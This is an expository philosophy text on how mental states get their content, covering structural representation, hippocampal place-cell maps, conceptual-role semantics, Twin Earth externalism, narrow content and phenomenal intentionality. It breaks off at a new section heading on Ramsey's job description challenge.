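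Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, describes a device whose inner workings do not settle what it computes. The device takes two groups of shapes as input. It divides each shape into as many pieces as there are shapes in the other group, then joins each piece from one group to a piece from the other. Suppose the first group has two shapes with a total area of 6, and the second has three shapes with a total area of 9. Each group becomes six pieces, so the output is six shapes with a total area of 15. The device has multiplied the numbers of shapes (2 × 3) and added their areas (6 + 9).

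If a school uses the device to teach children their times tables, it is a multiplier, and the number of shapes represents the answer. If a printer uses it to work out how much ink two patterns will need, it is an adder, and the area represents the answer. The inside of the device is the same in both cases, so we need to know which task it performs to know what its states represent, and even which differences between them matter.

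Shea is a realist because he thinks that inner states and their relations to the world are real, and that content consists of such relations, so he holds that a creature's states would have content even if nobody found it useful to say so. He is also a pluralist, because he doubts that the same relations or the same kind of function give every representation its content. He thinks theories based on information, structure and selection each drew on different evidence, such as cells in the visual cortex, rats' maps of their surroundings and the dances of bees, and each failed when philosophers applied it to every case. His 2018 theory covers only subpersonal representations and leaves open whether beliefs, which people can cite as reasons, get their content in some other way.

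### Two matching frogs

If a second lightning strike produced an exact duplicate of a frog, then on Millikan's theory the original frog's state would mean *food* and the duplicate's would mean nothing. On Shea's theory, the duplicate's states may come to mean something once snapping has kept it alive for a while. On both theories, the content of the original frog's state is not internally fixed, because it depends on events outside the frog's body, many of them before it hatched.

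The state's content is still original and interpreter-independent, because natural selection and meals have no content for the state to inherit and don't depend on an interpreter. Even if Bergman is right that the content is somewhat indefinite, an observer who chose to call it *fly* would not make it more definite.

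## Can structure or role in reasoning settle what a state represents?

On a walker's map, dots mark a church, a bridge and a farm. The church's dot is nearer to the bridge's dot than to the farm's, as the church is on the ground. The distances between the dots match the distances between the places, though the dots look nothing like the places themselves. A walker can therefore measure the map to find out how far the bridge is from the farm, even if nobody ever wrote that distance down.

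Some philosophers think parts of the brain contain structural representations, which are sets of representations in which relations among the vehicles represent relations among the things they stand for. Artiga (2026) uses "structuralism" for the view that these representations are a distinctive kind because a system exploits the correspondence between the two sets of relations. If structuralists are right, a theory that covers only one state and its causes at a time will leave out part of what gives the state its content.

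### What it takes to share a structure

The mathematician Max Newman gave a clear definition of sameness of structure in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). In his example, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, and D knows A, but A and C are strangers, and so are B and D. You can map this group by drawing a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is a very different relation from knowing someone.

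More generally, let V be a relation among vehicles, H a relation among things in the world, and *f* a mapping that assigns one of those things to each vehicle. The mapping preserves structure if, for every pair of vehicles,

V(*v*₁, *v*₂) if and only if H(*f*(*v*₁), *f*(*v*₂))

A one-to-one mapping of this kind between the vehicles and the things is an isomorphism. Shea uses a slightly looser notion that allows two vehicles to stand for the same thing.

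Robert Cummins (1996) built a theory of content on isomorphism. His best-known example is a toy car that steers by a slit in a card. As the car moves, cogs on its axle pull the card past a pin, and the pin turns the wheels to follow the bends in the slit. If you put the car at the start of a track whose bends match the slit, it will reach the end without touching the sides, even though it can't detect them.

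Cummins holds that a structure represents whatever is isomorphic to it, regardless of what caused the structure or how anyone uses it. His example is a car steered by a slit in a card. Error is possible because the car applies the card to a particular track, which Cummins calls the target. If the target bends left where the slit bends right, the card is wrong about the target, although it correctly represents some other track. The card's content would not depend on an interpreter. However, the card represents every track with the same shape as the slit, so explaining error depends mostly on explaining what makes one track the target.

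### Four states and four places

Suppose an animal has four internal states, 1 to 4, linked in a ring, so that each tends to activate its two neighbors. The animal lives in a park where paths join the gate to the pond, the pond to the café, the café to the statue, and the statue back to the gate. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the states with the places one to one. To preserve the links, state 1 can go with any of the four places, and state 2 must then go with one of the two places next to it. That settles where the other two go, so 4 × 2 = 8 mappings preserve the links. Here are three of them, and one that fails:

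| Mapping | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Preserves the links? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Gate | Pond | Café | Statue | Yes |
| Moved round by one | Pond | Café | Statue | Gate | Yes |
| Reversed | Gate | Statue | Café | Pond | Yes |
| Two places swapped | Pond | Gate | Café | Statue | No, because no path joins the gate to the café |

We can infer from the structure that states 1 and 3 stand for places with no path between them, but not which places they are. If state 1 occurs only when the animal is at the gate, two mappings remain, which run round the park in opposite directions. If, in addition, state 2 occurs only when the animal is at the pond, one mapping remains.

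A less regular structure would also rule out some mappings. If the four paths had different lengths and the links had strengths to match, only one of the 24 mappings would preserve everything. But the states would match any other park with the same layout just as well, so something else has to connect them to this park.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied that this would tell us almost nothing, because any collection of things can have any structure, provided it has the right number of members. A structure requires only a suitable relation among the members, and on Russell's definition any list of pairs counts as a relation.

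The same problem affects the park. We can link four states in a ring in three ways, and each of the 24 mappings preserves the links in one of these rings. Even the mapping that failed in the table succeeds if we link the states in the order 2, 1, 3, 4. So if any relation among the states is allowed, structure doesn't exclude any of the mappings.

Newman anticipated the reply that only real relations count, not mere lists of pairs. In his example, four objects are named *a*, α, β and γ, and a relation holds between *a* and each of the others but between no other pair. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation that holds between exactly those pairs, even though the list looks arbitrary. Russell would then have to say that some real relations are more important than others. Newman thought we couldn't judge their importance if we knew only which things they hold between.

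Brain scientists can pick out a particular physical relation, such as one cell's tendency to activate another, and test whether it affects what happens next. Shea therefore counts a correspondence as exploitable only if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, and the relation in the world matters to the system's task functions. In his example, vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes, so some relation among the calls matches height. But a monkey that hears the eagle call doesn't compare it with the other two, so its response doesn't depend on this relation, and the calls don't represent height.

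This is a good but partial answer to Newman. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell, one on which we know only how many things there are and another on which we know how things are related but not which things they are. Requiring that the animal use the links among its states takes us from the first to the second, which reduces the possible mappings from 24 to 8. Choosing among the 8 requires some further connection between the states and the park.

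### Similarity as a cause of success

A defender of structural representation also has to show that the correspondence itself explains something. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that the correspondence can cause success. If a rat relies on the match between its internal map and a maze it has already learned, distorting the map should make the rat worse at finding food, and greater distortions should impair it more.

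An obvious objection is that the map's shape alone causes the rat's behavior, because distorting the map changes the behavior even if the maze stays the same. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that changing the rat's behavior is different from changing how successful it is. If you also altered the maze to fit the distorted map, the rat would behave differently but still find the food. Success depends on the fit between map and maze, so no fact about the map alone can explain it.

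They also need to distinguish maps from detectors. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so its shapes correspond to temperatures in an orderly way. But the thermostat would work just as well if the strip's shape at 33 degrees were closer to its shape at 17 degrees than to its shape at 34, as long as each shape still switched the furnace correctly. A map, by contrast, would be useless if its places were rearranged.

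A second difference is that a system can use a map offline, when the things the map represents are not affecting the system. Someone who knows a route well can react to what they see, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing, but someone planning next year's trip on a map isn't reacting to the streets, which might not exist yet.

In earlier work, Gładziejewski also required that a system be able to detect when its representation is wrong, as a rat might when it meets a wall where its map has an opening. Detecting the error would give the rat a way to correct its map, but the requirement seems too strong to apply to every representation, because a walker's map can be wrong even if the walker never finds out.

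### Maps in the rat's brain

The best-known candidate for a map in the brain is in the rat's hippocampus, where each place cell fires when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity* explains that Shea finds the map in how these cells are related, since cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. The cells are not physically laid out like a map, because neighboring cells need not stand for neighboring places.

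This relation matters most when the rat is still. Place cells then sometimes fire in rapid sequences that correspond to routes through space. When a sequence retraces a route the rat has already taken, scientists call it replay. Other sequences run ahead of the rat's movements. Ólafsdóttir, Barry and their colleagues report sequences for a space the rat has not yet entered, and these sequences depend on whether it expects a reward there.

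Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, tested whether place cell sequences predict where a rat will go. They trained four rats in a square arena, two meters across, with 36 wells. A rat first had to find liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well, and could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed the same all day but moved the next day. For the first 19 trials of each day, the search ended at a different well every time, so each trip home was between a new pair of places.

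The researchers recorded between 103 and 250 active cells at once in each session. They used the places where each cell usually fired to work out which positions the cells' activity stood for during short bursts while the rats were still. They found 2,028 bursts that traced a smooth path, lasting about a tenth of a second on average and covering between 40 centimeters and two meters. Sequences this orderly almost never appeared when the researchers shuffled the data by swapping the cells' identities or moving the places where they usually fired.

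When a rat was away from home, the paths ended at the home well more often than anywhere else. They were also closer to the route the rat was about to take than to the one it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the paths tended to point there instead.

In Shea's explanation, which he presents as a simplification, the rat runs through several sequences that lead to food and follows the shortest. This would work because cells that activate one another stand for places close together, so a short sequence corresponds to a short route. He concludes that when two place cells activate one another, this represents that their places are near each other. Each cell is connected to its own place by its firing as the rat moves around, and the ring of states lacked this kind of connection. Neither this firing nor the links among the cells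 would be enough on its own.

However, Pfeiffer and Foster only recorded the sequences and did not alter them, so their results don't show that the rats used them to choose a route. The Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021) describes an experiment in which Gillespie found little evidence that replay matched a rat's next move. It more often matched places where the rat had recently found a reward. Gillespie's colleague Frank suggests that replay updates a map that another part of the brain could later use to plan. In PsyPost's *Scientists unlock the hidden workings of memory using neurofeedback in rats*, Frank also said that rats' deliberate recall of a place did not occur during the ripples of brain activity that usually accompany replay.

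These findings count against the idea that the rat chooses its route during replay. They count less against the claim that the cells form a map, since something else might use the links among them at another time. But rats may not always need this map. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a fixed goal when the hippocampus isn't working. In Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment the home well moved every day, so the hippocampus was more likely to be involved, but a new route alone is weak evidence that a rat used its map.

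### Are thermometers a kind of map?

Maley (2026) argues in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that a liquid thermometer is a simple structural representation, though Shea doesn't count it as one. In analog representation, one magnitude stands for another, and more of the first means more of the second. The liquid in a thermometer rises as the temperature rises, whereas a digital display changes from one pattern of digits to another. A thermometer has one such dimension, while a grayscale photograph has more, because positions in the picture preserve positions in the scene and shades preserve brightness. Maley thinks maps differ from thermometers only in the number and kind of their dimensions.

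This also lets Maley exclude arbitrary relations. You could match 0 degrees with 12 centimeters of liquid, 1 degree with 44 and 2 degrees with 5, and then invent an ordering of heights that makes the mapping preserve structure. Maley doesn't count this as analog representation, because the invented ordering ignores the order that heights already have.

Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, objects that there is no structural representation unless computations act on the relations between states. A screen's brightness might vary in an orderly way with temperature, but if the system treats each level of brightness as a separate signal, the order makes no difference to it. Adding more dimensions wouldn't change this. Maley's theory can allow for such cases because it is meant to classify representations, not to explain what makes something a representation. It therefore can't explain what fixes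 a state's content either, and Maley accepts that we need independent evidence for that.

Structural representations also probably don't all use magnitudes. In Newman's drawing of four acquaintances, only the presence or absence of a line between dots matters, so you could move the dots anywhere on the page and the drawing would represent the same group. The drawing preserves relations as clearly as any map does, even if Maley could treat it as a different kind of representation.

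### Meaning as a role in thinking

Links between states might also matter to content without mirroring anything. The concept *and* has no object to correlate with and no obvious structure to copy. It seems to be the concept *and* because of how people reason with it. Someone who believes that it is raining and also believes that it is cold can conclude that it is raining and cold. From this conclusion, they can infer either part.

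Conceptual-role semantics applies this idea to thought in general. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed versions of it in the 1970s and 1980s. On this view, a state has its content because of its links to perception, to other states and to action. For example, Anna's belief that the shop is open might result from seeing a light in the window. It leads her to stop believing that the shop is closed and, if she wants milk, to go there. A state with entirely different causes and effects would not be that belief.

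The theory explains how people can think about one thing in two ways. The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus, but someone who doesn't know this may expect to see one at dawn and the other at dusk. If content depended only on which object a thought is about, the two thoughts would have the same content, even though they play different roles in the person's reasoning.

For some logical concepts, role in reasoning seems to settle what makes a thought true. Suppose a thinker uses a connective, ∗, according to two rules: from P and Q together, infer P ∗ Q; and from P ∗ Q, infer P and infer Q. If these inferences never lead from truth to falsehood, then P ∗ Q must be true when P and Q are both true, by the first rule, and false when either is false, by the second, so ∗ must mean *and*.

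Not every set of rules works like this. In 1960 Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which lets you infer "P tonk Q" from P, and Q from "P tonk Q". If P is true and Q is false, the first rule requires "P tonk Q" to be true and the second requires it to be false. So having an inferential role doesn't guarantee a coherent meaning. The argument about *and* also assumes that the inferences preserve truth, so it doesn't yet explain content in naturalistic terms.

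### If every link counts

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that conceptual-role semantics leads to an extreme form of holism, on which a state's content depends on all of the thinker's other states. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A concept's content depends on its links to other states.
2. No principle separates the links that matter to content from those that only reflect what the thinker happens to believe.
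3. So all the links matter.
4. No two people have exactly the same links.
5. So no two people share a concept.

Suppose Anna learns that the corner shop sells stamps. She can now make new inferences about it, so on this view her concept of the shop has changed. If Ben says the shop doesn't sell stamps, he isn't disagreeing with her, because his thought has a different content. If no two people who believe that it is raining believe the same thing, it would also be hard to explain why they tend to take umbrellas.

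The natural reply is to reject the second step. Perhaps the inference from "this is a bachelor" to "this is unmarried" matters to the concept *bachelor*, while the inference to "this person owns few plates" does not. This requires something like the distinction Quine attacked, between sentences true because of their meaning and sentences true because of the facts. The distinction looks secure for *and*, because someone who refused to infer either part from "P and Q" would not have that concept. It is much harder to draw for *horse*, because someone who came to believe that horses were robots would have given up nearly every ordinary belief about horses, yet the new belief would still seem to be about horses.

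The third step is also questionable. No sharp line separates tall people from everyone else, but it doesn't follow that everyone is tall. Likewise, some links could matter more than others even if nobody can say exactly where the important ones end.

Other philosophers accept that people's concepts differ slightly and say that similar content is enough for communication and psychology. Fodor and Lepore replied that we can compare two roles only if we can already tell which of Anna's states correspond to which of Ben's. Pairing the states by their content assumes what the theory should explain. Pairing them by the pattern of links alone may produce several equally good matches, as it did with the park.

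### From role to reference

Even if Anna and Ben have matching networks of inferences, we still need to know what makes a state in those networks about horses. Inferences connect thoughts to other thoughts. If they alone determined what a thought represents, Newman's problem would return, because many different sets of things could fit the same pattern of inferences.

Block proposed in 1986 that content has two factors. The first is a state's role inside the head, which explains how the thinker reasons and acts. The second is the state's relation to things outside the head, which determines what it refers to and may need a causal theory to explain it. What is inside the head would fix the first factor but might not fix the second.

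Fodor and Lepore asked what makes the two factors, a state's role in reasoning and its truth conditions, match. If they are independent, a state could have the role of the thought that 4 is a prime number but be true if and only if water is wet. Such a state would arguably be useless, since nothing the thinker did because of it would have anything to do with water, and that may explain why we never find one. A two-factor theorist should also say whether such a state is possible and, if so, what it means.

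Harman avoided the split by extending roles into the world. He included in the role of *horse* both the horses that cause Anna to think of horses and what she then does to them, such as feeding them. This builds a connection to horses into the concept's role, but it also raises the disjunction problem. Anna may mistake the cow for a horse on a dark night and offer it a carrot, and the idea of a role doesn't explain why the cow isn't part of what fixes the concept's content.

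## Is content fixed by the brain alone, or by conscious experience?

Content is intrinsic in the strictest sense if it is fixed internally, so that exact duplicates must share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* suggests that most people, if they considered it, would say all mental content is intrinsic in this sense. As Descartes argued, it seems that our perceptions and beliefs could be just as they are even if the world were nothing like we think. Causal theories and teleosemantics imply that not all content is fixed internally, but both have serious problems. Two thought experiments from the 1970s are meant to show that duplicates can think different things, whichever theory of content is correct.

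### A planet without water

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, describes Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that a different liquid, XYZ, fills its lakes and falls as rain. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell XYZ from water, and people on Twin Earth call it "water". In 1750, before chemists knew what water consists of, Oscar lives on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth. They have the same feelings and inner monologue. Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" still refers to H₂O, while his twin's refers to XYZ.

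Putnam was writing about words, but other philosophers soon applied the argument to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet. His twin has never come across water, so it is hard to see how he could have beliefs about it.

The argument needs three premises:

1. In 1750, people used "water" for whatever is the same liquid as their local samples.
2. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on their hidden composition, not on how they look or taste.
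3. What a person's thought is about goes with what their word refers to.

One could reject the first premise and say that in 1750 the word "water" applied to any clear, drinkable liquid, or that nothing yet settled what it applied to, as with Dennett's tribe and their word "glug". Putnam replies that someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" assumes that it holds the same liquid other people call water. If the glass turned out to contain gin, the speaker would withdraw the remark. Finding out whether two liquids are the same may take years of research, so people in 1750 could have been wrong to call XYZ "water" without being able to discover the mistake.

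A smaller problem is that human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar's twin can't be an exact duplicate. Putnam's example of trees avoids this. He could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people could tell the difference. If a duplicate of Putnam lived where people had switched the two words, the duplicate's "elm" would refer to beeches.

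### Arthritis in the thigh

Other people matter even more in a similar case from Burge (1979), *Individualism and the mental*. A man has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it in his wrists for years, but he also thinks it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor says that arthritis affects only the joints, he accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

Burge then imagines the same man with the same bodily history and experiences, but in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to similar ailments outside the joints. No word he knows in that community means arthritis, so Burge concludes that he has no beliefs about arthritis. His belief about his thigh may even be true. That belief has different content, although the only other difference is how the people around him use a word.

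This argument requires that the man really has the concept of arthritis, despite his mistake about it. Gabriel Segal denies this. He suggests that the man has a broader concept of his own and wrongly associates it with the English word. But in that case the doctor has only taught him what a word means, and he could keep his belief about his thigh. Instead, he gives it up, which suggests that he meant to be thinking about whatever doctors call arthritis.

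Segal has a better argument from concepts like phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so it can't have given the concept its content, but the concept still helps explain what those chemists did. Segal suspects that internally fixed content would explain people's behavior just as well when the substance does exist. However, the example doesn't exclude Burge's social factor, because those chemists learned the word from one another.

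Externalism is the view that duplicates can differ in content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes it as the more popular position. Thoughts can still be in the head if externalism is true, just as a genuine banknote can be in Anna's wallet even though it is genuine only because of where it came from.

### Do explanations of behavior need internal content?

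When Oscar and his twin are thirsty, they walk to the pump and work the handle in exactly the same way. Fodor argued in 1987 that psychology therefore needs narrow content, which is another name for content that is internally fixed:

1. People act as they do because of the contents of their beliefs and desires.
2. What a thing has the power to cause depends only on its internal features.
3. Ordinary content depends partly on surroundings.
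4. So beliefs and desires must also have narrow content, which explains what people do.

The second premise can be true even though Oscar's pumping gets him water and his twin's doesn't, because we have to compare what two people can do in the same place. An astronaut who lifts a hundred-kilogram weight on the Moon isn't necessarily stronger than someone who can't lift it on Earth. Similarly, if Oscar and his twin swapped planets, each would get the liquid that the other used to get.

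Burge replied that scientists often identify causal powers relative to normal surroundings. Even if a surgeon could replace a heart with an organ whose function is to pump waste, it would be reasonable to count the two as different kinds of organ. In the same way, even if everything that moves Oscar's arm is inside him, it can be right to call one of those causes a belief about water.

Burge's reply seems right. Narrow content would explain why both men work the handle, but so would one man's belief about water and the other's belief about XYZ. Fodor later defended a weaker version of the second premise, and by 1995 he no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology.

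A different argument for narrow content comes from Saul Kripke's example of Pierre. Pierre grows up in France and believes what he would express as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, learns English without translating, and decides that London is not pretty, never realizing that it is the same city. His two beliefs contradict each other if we describe them by the city they concern, but he hasn't reasoned badly. We therefore need a kind of content that depends on how he thinks about the city. Robert Stalnaker accepts this but points out that how the world seems to Pierre may depend on his surroundings.

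### What duplicates might share

If Oscar and his twin share a content, that content can't be "water is wet", because only Oscar believes that. The shared content might be "the clear liquid in the lakes around here is wet", but what "liquid" and "lake" mean may depend on surroundings too.

Fodor proposed in 1987 that narrow content is a function from surroundings to ordinary content. The relevant surroundings are those in which a person acquired a concept, so Oscar would not start thinking about XYZ as soon as he landed on Twin Earth. Suppose he looks at a beaker and thinks that it contains water:

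| Where his concept comes from | Beaker contains H₂O | Beaker contains XYZ | Beaker contains sulfuric acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with H₂O | True | False | False |
| Contact with XYZ | False | True | False |

Each row shows one ordinary content the thought could have, and Fodor's narrow content is the rule that selects the row. The rule is neither true nor false, so some philosophers doubt that it is content.

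However, the whole table gives a condition that duplicates share: the thought is true if the beaker contains the same stuff that the thinker's concept came from. More formally, let N(*w*) be the ordinary content the thought has if the thinker acquired it in situation *w*, and let N(*w*)(*v*) be the truth value of that content in situation *v*. The shared condition is then

D(*w*) = N(*w*)(*w*)

Philosophers call this the diagonal proposition. To work it out, we must decide which situations contain the same thought. An inner sentence that means *water is wet* in Oscar might mean *dogs have fur* in some other possible thinker, and we don't want to count that case. Requiring the sentence to have the same ordinary content would exclude Oscar's twin, and requiring the same narrow content would be circular, because narrow content is what we are trying to work out.

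Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, avoids this by asking what a thinker should conclude on learning how the world is. If Oscar learned that the liquid in the lakes around him had always been XYZ, he should conclude that water is XYZ. Whether water would have been XYZ if the lakes had contained XYZ is a different question, and the answer is no. Chalmers therefore gives each thought two contents. Its epistemic intension is its truth or falsity for each way the world might turn out to be, as far as anyone can tell without evidence. Its subjunctive intension is its truth or falsity in situations treated as merely hypothetical. Oscar's thoughts about water have the same epistemic intensions as his twin's but different subjunctive intensions.

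Chalmers applies the same idea to arthritis in *Reply to Schiffer's "Mental Content and Epistemic Two-Dimensional Semantics"*. The patient's concept picks out roughly whatever people in his community call "arthritis", and this content is plausibly the same in both of Burge's situations.

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne raised a problem for theories of this kind in 2018. They imagine Mirror Man, who has a perfectly symmetrical brain and thinks "Kit is human" once in each half. "Kit" refers to a person on his left in one thought and to a wax figure on his right in the other. The thoughts are internally alike, so they should have the same narrow content. But one is true and the other is false, even though they belong to the same thinker at the same time. Chalmers replies that mirror images may not be exactly alike, and that content could depend on which particular thought it belongs to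 and still be internal. The second reply, however, means that exact duplicates need not share all their contents.

Chalmers's theory also has limits. It applies most easily to creatures that can reason about how the world might turn out, so it may not cover a frog or a group of cells in Anna's visual system. And it describes the world in words that, unlike "water", mean the same on both planets. Even if there are enough such words, we still need to know what gives the concepts they express their content. The roles of states inside the head don't seem to be enough, since Newman's objection and the permutation argument suggest that many different sets of things could fit the same roles.

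### Content from experience

Some philosophers think that conscious experience helps fix what mental states represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) defines phenomenal intentionality as content that a state has because of what it is like to be in that state. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, such content exists and all other content derives at least partly from it.

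Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended this kind of content in 2002. When you see a red pen on a table, the red looks like a feature of the pen, and the pen looks as if it is at a certain distance from you. They argue that you couldn't have that experience without its presenting things this way. They also think that conscious thoughts have a distinctive feel. Their main argument concerns two people who have exactly the same experiences throughout their lives:

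1. Their perceptions share many contents.
2. It also feels to them as if they accept and reject the same things, so they share beliefs about what they perceive.
3. Their other conscious thoughts feel the same too and are connected to these beliefs, so they also share many beliefs about other things.

To conclude that content is fixed internally, Horgan and Tienson add the premise that what experience is like depends only on what is inside a person. Suppose a copy of Anna's brain sits in a vat, where a computer has given it the same signals as hers for years. When Anna sees the shop, it seems that the copy would have the same experience and would also think that there is a shop ahead, although only Anna would be right.

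Robert Wilson objects that our intuitions about such brains depend on which theory we already accept. Dretske, for example, thought that experience itself depends on history. We also have reason to doubt that the copy is thinking about shops, since it has had no more contact with them than Oscar's twin has had with water. It is more plausible that something seems square and bright to the copy. The example therefore supports the theory better for perception than for most beliefs.

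### Which Bob?

Suppose Alice and her duplicate on Twin Earth each have a brother called Bob. Both think "Bob is happy", and everything feels the same to them, but each is thinking about her own brother. Experience doesn't seem to explain this difference.

Brian Loar answered that experience gives a thought only an inner directedness, as if it referred to something. Relations to the outside world determine what it actually refers to, and the inner content determines which of those relations matter. If so, what the two Alices share doesn't by itself make their thoughts true or false. Katalin Farkas and David Pitt think this concedes too much to externalism. On Farkas's view, the two thoughts have the same content, which is true or false only relative to a context, much as "I am tired" is true or false relative to a speaker. Both sides agree on which Bob must be happy for each thought to be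 true, so they disagree mainly about whether to call this a difference in content.

Perception may be different. Charles Siewert argued in 1998 that if it looks to you as if there is something X-shaped in front of you, your experience is accurate or inaccurate without anyone having to interpret it. David Papineau denies that experiences have truth conditions simply because of their conscious features, as Mendelovici (2023) reports in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*.

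### Rabbits, sums and colors

Quine's linguist could not tell whether "gavagai" meant *rabbit* or *undetached part of a rabbit*, and Ben's past answers fitted both plus and quus. But when Anna thinks about a rabbit, it seems definite that she isn't thinking about an undetached part of one. Horgan, Tienson and George Graham argue that physical facts don't determine content in such cases but experience does, because the two thoughts feel different.

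The view that conscious experience fixes content requires thoughts to have a feel of their own. Horgan and Tienson give the example of "Time flies!", which can be a cliché or an order to time insects in a race. The words sound the same, but understanding them feels different in each case. Critics reply that the difference may lie in mental images, such as a picture of insects. Angela Mendelovici tried to rule this out with two figures, one with a thousand sides and one with a million. Both look like circles, and one person might use "megagon" for the first by mistake while another uses it correctly for the second. If thinking about the two figures feels different, neither the image nor the word explains why, but it isn't obvious that it does feel different.

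In a similar test, Wilson had the thought that George Bush was president and noticed mental images of a speech on television. After a short break, he had the same thought again without noticing any such images. This suggests that a thought's content doesn't require one particular feel, though several different feels might still produce the same content.

Addition is an even harder case for the view that conscious experience fixes content. The experience of thinking about addition would have to determine the correct answers to sums too long for anyone to read, and nobody has explained how it could.

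Adam Pautz points out another drawback of the argument. If physical facts don't determine content but experience does, then physical facts don't determine experience either, which physicalists will reject. Physically identical brains could then, in principle, have different contents, so content would be determined by something about the thinker but not by the brain alone.

Color provides a separate argument against causal theories and teleosemantics, which imply that an experience of red represents something like a surface's tendency to reflect certain wavelengths of light (its reflectance). But red looks like a simple quality spread over the surface, and Pautz and Mendelovici argue that the experience represents this quality. On their view, if physical surfaces have no such quality, every experience of color is mistaken. A defender of causal theories could say that we see reflectance without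 recognizing it as reflectance, just as Oscar thought about H₂O without knowing its composition. This reply explains how we could represent reflectance, but not why red looks simple.

### States that nobody experiences

Anna believes that grass is green even while she is thinking about milk, and her visual system computes depth in ways she never notices. If all content comes from experience, we need to explain how these states could have content.

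Searle's answer is the connection principle, which ties all genuine content to possible consciousness. In outline, his argument is:

1. Every state with content represents things in a particular way. For example, Lois can want to meet Superman without wanting to meet Clark Kent, though they are the same man.
2. Only consciousness can determine which way that is.
3. So a state has content only if it is conscious or is a disposition to produce conscious states.

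Anna's belief about grass passes this test because she would consciously think that grass is green if somebody asked her. The processes in her visual system don't pass, so on Searle's view they have no content.

The second premise is doubtful, because conceptual-role semantics can explain, without mentioning consciousness, how Lois's two desires would differ. Fodor and Lepore objected that no account of what it takes for a state to be potentially conscious makes the principle both plausible and a threat to cognitive science. Another problem is that some beliefs seem to conflict with what a person consciously thinks. In an example based on Christopher Peacocke's work, a man sincerely rejects sexism whenever he thinks about it, but consistently behaves in sexist ways. We might say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs, although he isn't disposed to think sexist thoughts.

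Uriah Kriegel accounts for such cases by combining experience with interpretivism. On his view, an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter would attribute that content to it. This interpreter is perfectly rational and knows every fact except those about derived content. The theory avoids an infinite regress because the interpreter's own thoughts get their content from experience. It also allows Anna's visual system to have content. But that content and the content of her belief about grass when she isn't thinking about it are both derived and depend on an interpreter. It is also odd for an actual belief to get its content from the thoughts of somebody who may not exist.

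Mendelovici instead denies that unconscious states have genuine content. She accepts that they guide behavior, correlate with things in the world, and can usefully be treated as representing those things, so she thinks scientists can keep their explanations. She also thinks conscious thoughts have too thin a feel to account for everything we take them to be about, and that much of their apparent content is therefore not genuine either. David Bourget, who agreed in 2025 that their feel is thin, has argued that thoughts can derive further content from other experiences. Pitt and Sam Coleman suggest that some apparently unconscious states may have a feel we are unaware of, but it is hard to see how anyone could test this.

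In *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, Piccinini calls the theory that conscious experience fixes content a "nonstarter" because so much content is unconscious. Mendelovici and Bourget reply that explaining the representations posited by brain science is an "easy" problem. The "hard" problem, they say, is to explain the aboutness we notice when we see a blue cup or think that 2 + 2 = 4, and we shouldn't assume that this aboutness is the same as what brain science posits. They are right that this assumption needs an argument, but so does the claim that they differ. If misrepresentation explains why a rat misses its food, the rat's states already have much of what a theory of content is meant to explain.

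### Is this one mystery in place of another?

There is no accepted explanation of why brain activity is accompanied by experience, so appealing to experience may not seem to explain much. Defenders of the theory reply that experience is at least clearly sufficient for content. It is hard to imagine a reddish experience that doesn't represent red, whereas one can easily wonder why a state should represent anything just because red things cause it. As Woodward puts this objection, causal relations alone can't give things content.

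However, this may seem obvious only because "reddish experience" already describes the experience by its content. Brie Gertler pointed out that content might instead give rise to experience. Many philosophers who think every experience has content hope to explain consciousness in this way.

The charge is more serious for some versions of the theory than for others. In some versions, including one Ben White defended in 2026, experiences are more basic than content and produce it. Those experiences can't themselves be about anything, so we still need to know how they produce states that are. Pitt and Mendelovici say that having an experience and having its content are the same thing. We then don't need to explain how one produces the other, but this explains content in simpler terms only if we can describe experience without mentioning what it presents. Their view might still be true even if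 we can't, and then an explanation of experience would also explain content.

The theory doesn't specify that explanation. Experience might consist in relations to the environment, as some externalists believe. Content would then still come from experience, but duplicates in different surroundings might differ in both.

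## What would show that a brain state is a representation?

Theories of content mostly assume that certain brain states represent something, and try to explain what they represent. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that it is more pressing to explain what a state does in the brain that makes it a representation and not just a link in a causal chain. He called this the job description challenge. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, quotes Ramsey's requirement that a state's content be "in some way pertinent to how it is used".

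### Why a detector is not enough

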